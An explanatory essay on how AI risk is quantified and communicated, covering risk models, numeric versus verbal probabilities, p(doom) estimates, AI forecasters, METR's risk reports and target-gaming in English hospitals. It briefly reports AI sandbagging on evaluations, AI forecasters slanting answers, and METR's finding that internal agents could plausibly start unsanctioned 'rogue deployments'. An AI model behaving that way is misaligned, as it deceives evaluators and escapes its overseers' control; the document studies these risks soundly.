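Some modellers avoid exact probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use methods that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants, and ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework multiplies three probabilities: that an AI system has a dangerous capability, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm.

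Bands stop an assessor from writing 3.7% based on a hunch, but the uncertainty still grows when probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three probabilities lies between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. The range for the hypothetical ransomware loss is about as wide, since $1.3 million to $972 million covers almost exactly three tenfold bands.

The framework differs more in how it looks for dangers. SaferAI starts largely from known attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace paths from the system to possible harms and from harms back to the system, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each band. This could reveal dangers that nobody had thought of as a scenario, including some that come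 from the system's own behaviour. It could also reveal more dangers than anyone has time to study, and Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming.

Neither approach can copy the engineers' methods exactly. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers. Nobody can yet break a large neural network down into parts like these, and an AI system may fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

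A risk model can still be useful before anyone has a reliable estimate of the total risk. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides the danger into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. Its main finding is that to build a very destructive worm, attackers need a rare kind of software flaw that lets it spread without anyone clicking on anything. A government could watch for AI systems that find such flaws even if it didn't know how much damage a worm would cause in an average year.

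More ambitious models need many more numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network covers both attacks and defences, and is meant to show when a threat has crossed a threshold. In a full network, an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of yes and no.

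### Problems the modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists what is wrong with such models. People from SaferAI and from the projects that use bands and Bayesian networks later wrote the list together, after a workshop with 22 experts.

Most current models treat their inputs as unrelated, which is seldom justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Five inputs form ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten inputs form 45, so a modeller who tries to include every correlation soon has more correlations to estimate than inputs. SaferAI's models also don't account for more criminals trying an attack once it succeeds more often.

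A shared error in the test scores could matter even more. Testers may fail to draw out an AI system's full ability, or the system may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Every risk model that relies on those scores would then underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such an error would outweigh every other input if they included it.

Modellers can't fix these problems just by adding detail. The workshop's participants doubted that more complicated models were worthwhile with so little data, because a detailed model can seem accurate even when its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Models also go out of date as attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, and participants worried that too few people work on risk models to keep them current. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, researchers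 will also find it harder to learn the baseline, which is what an attack would have achieved without AI.

Nobody has checked the models against real losses, and the worst events they describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could run an uplift study to measure how much AI helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the model's prediction for that step. They could also vary each input to see which ones change the estimate, which would show where better evidence is most needed. A model can pass such a check and still be wrong.

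Using AI models as experts is circular, because the models estimating the danger are much like the ones being assessed. They may share the same blind spots, and a more capable model might also detect the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Participants still wanted to study the idea further, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce and expensive.

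Any set of scenarios also omits most possible dangers, so many estimates are probably lower bounds. Underestimating the risk matters less when choosing between safeguards than when checking the risk against a fixed limit. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and looking at where they agree. For example, the estimated yearly loss from an AI system might be $10 million in one model and $200 million in another, while safeguard A prevents more of the loss than safeguard B in both.

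## Do numbers express uncertain risk better than words?

A cautious modeller whose estimate could be $10 million or $200 million might prefer to write "significant", because such an uncertain figure may seem worse than none. American intelligence analysts long made the same choice. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites an official explanation that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

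They also describe a case in which the vaguer wording did harm. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The officer who drafted the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion.

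Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent describes a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The team had agreed on that phrase, but when Kent asked each member what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers of climate reports have similar trouble, even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its terms. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the definitions.

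### What rounding costs

A number that readers understand correctly may still be more precise than the forecaster's knowledge justifies. If so, rounding it should not make it less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

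Everyone answered in percentages. The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and scored it again. With three levels of confidence, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

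The table shows how much this raised the error on a typical (median) question. Superforecasters are people who finished a year of the tournament in the top 2%.

| Forecasters | Seven phrases from US intelligence guidelines | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
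| All forecasters | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Most forecasters lost very little accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to seven well-chosen phrases. Rounding to low, medium and high reduced accuracy considerably more, and the best forecasters lost the most. A forecaster who says 95%, and is right 95% of the time, has an average Brier score of 0.0475. Rounding those forecasts to 83.3%, the midpoint of the top third of the scale, raises the score to about 0.061, which is 29% worse. Rounding does less harm to someone whose forecasts are mostly guesses, because they contain less information.

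These figures measure only the loss from having too few categories, because the rounding assumes that readers translate each phrase into the right number. Kent's colleagues could not do that with a phrase they had written themselves, so the actual loss from using words is probably larger than the table shows.

Friedman told US Holocaust Memorial Museum staff, who wrote about the study, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That matters for AI catastrophes, since a single "low" category can cover both one in ten and one in a million. But the tournament's forecasts were made an average of 76 days before a question closed, and none looked several years ahead. The study is therefore good evidence that people can tell a 5% chance from a 15% chance of an election upset next spring, but weak evidence that they can do the same for events in 2050.

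In survey experiments, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. When the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters. So false precision may be a greater danger for people who estimate probabilities than for people who receive them.

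### When a matrix ranks risks backwards

Many organizations compromise between words and numbers by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) shows that these matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

The simplest risk matrix has four cells. Suppose a company calls a yearly chance above 50% "likely" and damage above $5 million "severe". It rates a risk that is both as high, a risk that is only one as medium, and a risk that is neither as low.

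| Risk | Yearly chance | Damage | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $3.5 million | Low | $1.4 million |
| B | 65% | $1 million | Medium | $650,000 |
| C | 10% | $6.5 million | Medium | $650,000 |

A has the lowest rating, even though its expected loss is more than twice that of either B or C. A company might reasonably worry more about C if C would bankrupt it, but that wouldn't explain why B also ranks above A.

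In this example, the chance of a risk occurring starts at 75% and falls by ten percentage points for every extra $1 million of damage it would cause. Every "low" risk that follows this pattern has an expected loss of at least $1.25 million, and every "medium" risk has a smaller one. A manager who used the matrix to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Even without such a pattern, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

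It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together, but warns that the opposite pattern, where worse outcomes are less likely, may be common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu built a matrix from data on infections from blood transfusions, which follow that pattern. They confirmed the problem but found that its practical scope was limited. AI risks seem to follow the same pattern, because chatbots often make small mistakes but none has yet been seen to cause a global disaster. A matrix that covers both also needs a top severity category so wide that a hundred deaths and a hundred million could fall in the same cell.

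People also misread matrices that are correct. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants. In the first, people answered questions about flood risks shown either in one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph of text. The likelihood categories came from Britain's National Risk Register, in which each category is five times as likely as the one below it. Moving a risk down one category might cut its probability from 20% to 4%, or from 0.8% to 0.16%. Both changes look like a single step on the matrix, but the first removes 25 times as many percentage points.

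The matrices were not always better than the paragraph. In the second experiment, people understood the categories better when they were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. So a committee could do better by keeping the same grid and using labels that better reflect the differences between categories, or possibly by writing a few sentences instead.

Better labels don't improve how people choose a cell. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, write that organizations mostly rate AI risks by intuition, and that teams have an incentive to call a risk manageable because a higher rating may delay a launch. They propose replacing "how likely is a biased decision?" with 64 factors that a reviewer could verify, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias. But their method adds the factors up, so the result still depends on somebody's view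 of how much each one should count.

### Whether a range costs trust

Publishing a range is an obvious way to avoid false precision, but officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies that tested this. People noticed the uncertainty when they saw a range, but their trust changed little. Trust fell slightly, mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

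A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), similarly found that calling a figure uncertain without saying by how much lowered its perceived trustworthiness more than giving a range did. Older research was less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reported that in several studies, between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

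The newer studies concerned measurable facts. A range of 1.4% to 4.1% for a failed safeguard, like the one the imaginary release committee never saw, is close to that kind of fact, and omitting it to protect the testers' credibility would probably be a mistake. A range for the chance of human extinction is further from anything the studies tested.

### One percentage, many events

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could do so by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed that the fear was sincere and put the probability above 10% within ten years. People in the field call such a figure their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected other estimates,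 as high as safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. The best-known figure doesn't specify which of these outcomes it covers. At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom), or probability of doom. Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), and gave no date. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) reproduces a social media post that describes the question as being about the probability that AI "ends in disaster".

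A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a post about how widely AI forecasts vary, cited the Axios report for a 25% chance of "human extinction within the next few decades". The Axios report explains p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", but the words it quotes from Amodei don't mention extinction, and the post added the timeframe.

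The Forecasting Research Institute's own surveys are more careful. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of LEAP, a panel of experts, in May and June 2026. An earlier tournament, in 2022, asked AI experts and superforecasters about extinction. The table compares the median answers with the public figures and AIRO, the institute's automated forecast.

| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
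|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | No date | 10–20% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% |
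| AIRO, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

The LEAP experts gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and the larger one 2%. A newspaper could quote either figure as the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. That is inconsistent with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 unless the two panels were thinking of very different catastrophes.

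The period a forecast covers matters about as much. If the annual risk stayed constant, a 10% chance of extinction per decade would become about 54% by 2100, so Hubinger's figure is much further from the 2022 experts' 3% than it looks.

Forecasters can give very different estimates even for the same event and date. One of the two groups in 2022 gave a median eight times the other's. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. Different expectations about the pace of AI progress explain part of such gaps. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI improves slowly and 10% if it improves rapidly.

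### Forecasts by machine

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, on September 11, 2026. The institute picks the four models that score highest on an index of general ability, taking only one from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four answers.

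The first forecast put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The models estimate loss of control separately, as the chance that AI leaves humanity disempowered. For smaller disasters, they use thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million in damage. The AI companies' own definitions of severe harm imply a much higher value per death.

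AIRO is useful for comparing answers to the same question. The models also estimate how their forecasts would change if AI improved faster than predicted over the next six months. In that case, the forecast risk by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high. Human experts would tire of repeating this exercise every week.

The second digit of 0.47% is harder to defend. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged fivefold, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and the headline figure was 6%. Replacing Opus 5 with a newer model could change that figure even if nothing in the world had changed.

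The institute's main reason to trust AI forecasters is that one model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its post *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, that the AI models answered different questions, and that many of those questions concern weather, sport and markets, where access to data matters more than judgement. The company's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, which the test did not let them do.

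The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but a separate contest also suggests that the gap between human and AI forecasters is now small. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI models have probably caught up on questions that resolve within months, but neither they nor human forecasters have a track record on questions about 2050.

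### Can such numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think numbers don't express uncertain risk better than words. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "a forecaster said 10%" isn't one. They look for a better explanation in each way a forecaster could justify a probability.

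A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about. A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from the sizes and frequency of small ones, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI.

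The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Although the 2022 tournament lasted months and rewarded people for persuading each other, few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show whose judgement to trust, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing that the first is better.

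That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really had a one-in-a-million chance, seeing none of them happen would already suggest that 1% was too high. A forecasting institute could run such a test, but it wouldn't show whether skill at forecasting rare earthquakes or coups carries over to AI, so the lack of comparable events is the more serious objection.

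Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a p(doom) of 15% optimistic.

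The *Doom Debates* podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a claim given the evidence and doesn't require a set of similar events. This criticism is partly mistaken, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only to basing public policy on P(doom) estimates.

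A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is more damaging to their argument. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They recommend policies that would be helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. An official who rejects every number still has to act on some belief about the size of the risk, and calling it "negligible" is no easier to justify than estimating it at 0.01%.

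How much precision an organization needs depends on the decision. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above 0.02%. A person who believes 0.38% and another who believes 3% should both buy it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. A delay that costs $100 billion and also halves the probability is worthwhile only above 2%, so they would disagree about it. The essay's case is therefore strong against using p(doom) to justify very costly measures, and weaker against using it to justify cheap ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

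### What "plausibly" leaves open

An organization can also investigate the danger closely and report its conclusion in words. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents working inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust.

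METR's use of words makes its reasoning easy to follow. A critic can accept that the agents had the means and dispute the motive, which would be difficult if METR had published only "2%". The words describe what the agents could have done, and estimating how likely they were to do it requires a further step.

A company deciding how much to spend on monitoring needs a probability for that step, and METR's summary doesn't give one. One reader could take "plausibly" to mean that a rogue deployment had a 1% chance of happening, and another could take it to mean 0.01%. If those were also the chances that a rogue deployment would cause the $10 trillion disaster, the $1 billion safeguard would prevent $50 billion of expected damage by the first reader's estimate and $500 million by the second's, so only the first reader should buy it. In the risk report that METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic rated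 the catastrophic risk from AI that automates its research as "very low," which doesn't give a probability either.

"Small" is also hard to define. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, the term changes from a "small" rogue deployment to a "minimal" one. METR expects the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, but readers can't check that prediction without knowing how long a deployment must survive, and against what defences, to count as robust.

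The climate experiments suggest keeping the words and printing a range beside them. METR could define an event, such as a rogue deployment that goes unnoticed for a week at any of the four companies within a year, and give it a probability of, say, 0.5% to 5%. It would have very little data to defend that range. But readers could see whether the estimate had gone up when METR repeats the exercise, tentatively planned for late 2026.

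## What happened when public services were managed by numbers?

If METR published a probability of a rogue deployment every few months, the companies it assesses would want to bring the figure down. They could monitor their AI agents more closely, or argue that an agent that ran unnoticed for six days shouldn't count because the definition requires a week. Governments have used published numbers to manage hospitals, schools and other services for decades, and those services have responded in both ways.

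Goodhart's law describes what can go wrong with a number once people have a reason to change it. The economist Charles Goodhart derived it from Britain's attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. In the wording that Bevan and Hood quote in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" when somebody tries to use it for control. Suppose that hospitals with short recorded waits usually do treat people faster. Once managers can lose their jobs over the records, a short recorded wait may only mean that the hospital has changed how it records waits.

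In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related law that also covers damage to the service itself. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. A school that drops music lessons to practise for a reading test may report its scores honestly and still give its pupils a worse education. Both laws describe tendencies and can't be used to predict how much of a reported improvement will be real.

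### Law schools and their ranking

Reactivity includes honest responses to being measured as well as cheating. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied reactivity in American law schools, which US News & World Report ranks. According to the abstract reprinted in ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?*, they identified two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

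A ranking can become accurate because people act on it. Suppose two equally good schools are ranked eight places apart because of a small difference in one year's figures. Stronger applicants choose the higher-ranked school, its students' test scores rise, and the next ranking reflects a real gap that the previous one created.

Commensuration puts every law school on one scale. A school that trains lawyers for poor rural counties has a different purpose from one that supplies corporate firms in New York, but the ranking reduces that difference to a gap of 60 places. If the rural school admits a promising applicant with a low test score, it may fall further.

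Schools compete intensely for each place in the ranking because one can rise only if another falls. *Rating the Rankings* (Contexts, 2009), which draws on the same research, reports that schools devote substantial resources to improving their numbers whether or not this improves the education. A dean who thinks the ranking is worthless still loses applicants by ignoring it. A fixed target avoids this competition because every organization can meet it.

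### Targets in English hospitals

England's health service tried fixed targets on a large scale. In 2001 the Department of Health began a yearly rating, of up to three stars, for each National Health Service (NHS) trust, an organization that runs hospitals, ambulances or other care. The rating summarized about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most. Under this policy, which critics called "targets and terror", the department published the results, and managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs.

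The targets also became stricter. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital care fell from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a post from the health economics research group OHE. The table compares some of the results Bevan and Hood collected with what patients or inspectors found.

| Target | Reported result | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
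| Emergency departments deal with patients within four hours | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004/05 the official success rate was 96%, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported such a short stay |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | The worst trusts improved from about 40% to nearly 70% in three years | A third of trusts had "corrected" their response times |
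| Nobody waits over 12 months for planned admission by March 2003 | Almost nobody in England did, against 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors who checked 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three |

The ambulance records contain the clearest evidence of cheating. When a trust records its response times honestly, the number of calls tails off gradually from one minute to the next. Some trusts instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had shortened times that were between eight and nine. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also varied, from fewer than 10% at some trusts to more than 50% at others.

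Emergency departments used other methods to meet their targets. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed, and one response was to put the trolleys in hallways and call them beds.

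One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and this is probably an underestimate. Accurate reporting of new appointments would not have prevented this harm. Managing by targets relies on the assumption that the measured part can stand for the whole, which Bevan and Hood call synecdoche. They also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

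Governments can create a different problem when they base the next target on past performance. Soviet factory directors learned to beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a much better result would bring a much harder plan. Bevan and Hood report similar behavior over NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

Nobody systematically audited the figures, although many came from the trusts that the government was judging. Bevan and Hood therefore conclude that they can't tell how much of the improvement was genuine. In the investigations they cite, 7% to 33% of organizations had gamed the figures, but the investigations covered different targets and were not a representative survey.

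### Did patients really wait less?

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but not the same targets and sanctions. Scotland provides an estimate of how much England would have improved without the targets. A comparison of England alone, before and after 2001, would count any such improvement as an effect of the targets.

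Suppose the share of patients who wait over six months falls from 30% to 15% in England and from 20% to 12% in Scotland. We can use Scotland's fall of eight percentage points to estimate how far England's share would have fallen without the targets. The targets then account for the other seven points of England's 15-point fall. The actual effect was about six or seven points, according to a seminar summary from OHE (2016).

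The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that shorter waits fell too, though they were not the focus of the policy. They should have grown if hospitals had only moved patients who were close to the limit ahead of everybody else. OHE reports that a follow-up study found no loss of quality as measured by deaths and readmissions.

The comparison depends on the assumption that waits in England and Scotland would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would also exaggerate the effect if English hospitals misreported their waits more than Scottish ones did. But the targets probably did cut waiting, because the fall in shorter waits is hard to explain by cheating. Hospitals had little reason to falsify figures that nobody was punishing them for.

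Real improvement is compatible with the evidence of gaming. Suppose an ambulance trust reaches 50 of every 100 urgent calls in time. It hires more crews and reaches 68, then a clerk alters the times of seven others, and the trust reports 75. The reported improvement of 25 calls is too high, but 18 more callers still got help in time. The two studies also concentrate on different services. Ambulance staff can shorten a response time by altering the record, but a hospital would find it harder to invent an operation because the patient would know it hadn't happened.

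Similarly, the finding about quality is consistent with the 25 cases of lost vision. Patients who lose vision because of a missed appointment don't die of it, and they don't count as readmissions because the hospital never saw them. Average death and readmission rates could stay the same while these patients suffered serious harm.

The government had also chosen a problem that almost everybody wanted solved. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) suggests that targets may work when there is considerable agreement that performance must improve. Waiting times are also easier to compare fairly than the death rates in hospital report cards, which depend on how ill the patients were. Other goals were harder to reach with targets. The King's Fund, a health research charity, notes that the government met or made considerable progress on many of its health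 targets, but not on those for reducing inequalities in health.

### When regulators manage risks to themselves

An audit of the English waiting figures would have protected patients, but it could also have embarrassed the ministers who were announcing the improvements. Bevan and Hood raise the possibility that the government avoided an audit for this reason, but they don't prove it.

In 2006, Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell proposed a more general explanation, which they called risk colonization. They distinguish risks to society, such as contaminated food, from secondary risks to the institutions that regulate them, such as lawsuits, criticism and lost authority. In their theory, regulators who describe their work in terms of risk gradually start to manage the dangers to themselves in the same way.

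For example, a food regulator might decide to inspect low-risk restaurants only once every five years. This is a sensible use of inspectors, but the regulator has also admitted in writing that it will miss some problems. When people fall ill at one of those restaurants, journalists obtain its low-risk rating and ask why nobody had visited. The regulator then adds "criticism of inspection policy" to its list of risks and assigns staff to document every decision. This leaves them less time to inspect restaurants, which makes another failure more likely.

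Concern for reputation overlaps with blame avoidance, but officials don't need to be cynical to feel it. A regulator that loses public confidence may lose the power to protect anybody. Concern for its reputation can help the public, as long as critics notice the failures that matter most. The theory is hard to test because the same document can protect both the public and its author, and an outsider may not know which purpose came first.

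### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's government has an official AI risk score. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the country's public register of government AI, traces it to a 2019 directive on automated decisions. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems the directive covers, such as software that sorts visa applications or helps decide who gets a benefit.

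Officials using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) fill in a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risk. Each answer earns points, and the tool divides the risk points as follows.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 | 13% |
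| System, such as who built it | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm, such as whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data, such as the use of personal information | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at Level I (little to no impact). Level II (moderate impact) runs from 26% to 50%, Level III (high impact) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high impact) from 76% up. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review and for human involvement in decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside review from Level II up.

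The Treasury Board team weights each question by judging its importance relative to the others, according to Kaye (2024) in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. A system with the worst possible answers on impact, and no other points, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which puts it at Level II, "moderate". A real system with such effects would almost certainly earn points elsewhere, but it would need about 35 more to reach Level III.

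A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. If it earns less, it deducts nothing. Suppose a system has 98 risk points, which is 58% of the maximum and puts it at Level III, "high impact". With 61 mitigation points (79%), it stays there, but one more point (81%) lowers its score to 83.3, which is 49% of the maximum. That puts it at Level II, "moderate impact", where the requirements are less strict.

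The deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II if its original score is between 51% and about 59%. A system that starts at 90% stays at Level IV however many safeguards the department adds. The rule gives departments a reason to do more than the minimum, and a system with good safeguards is probably less dangerous. But the 15% comes off the whole score, whichever risks the safeguards address. A department could earn the last point it needs with a privacy measure, even if the main danger is that the system will wrongly refuse people a pension.

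A department can also get a lower risk score because it doesn't know an answer. The official instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it can make a system look less risky than it is. If a department with 88 points (52%) no longer knew the answer to a risk question on which it had scored four, it would drop to 84 points (just under 50%) and to Level II, even though the system was no safer.

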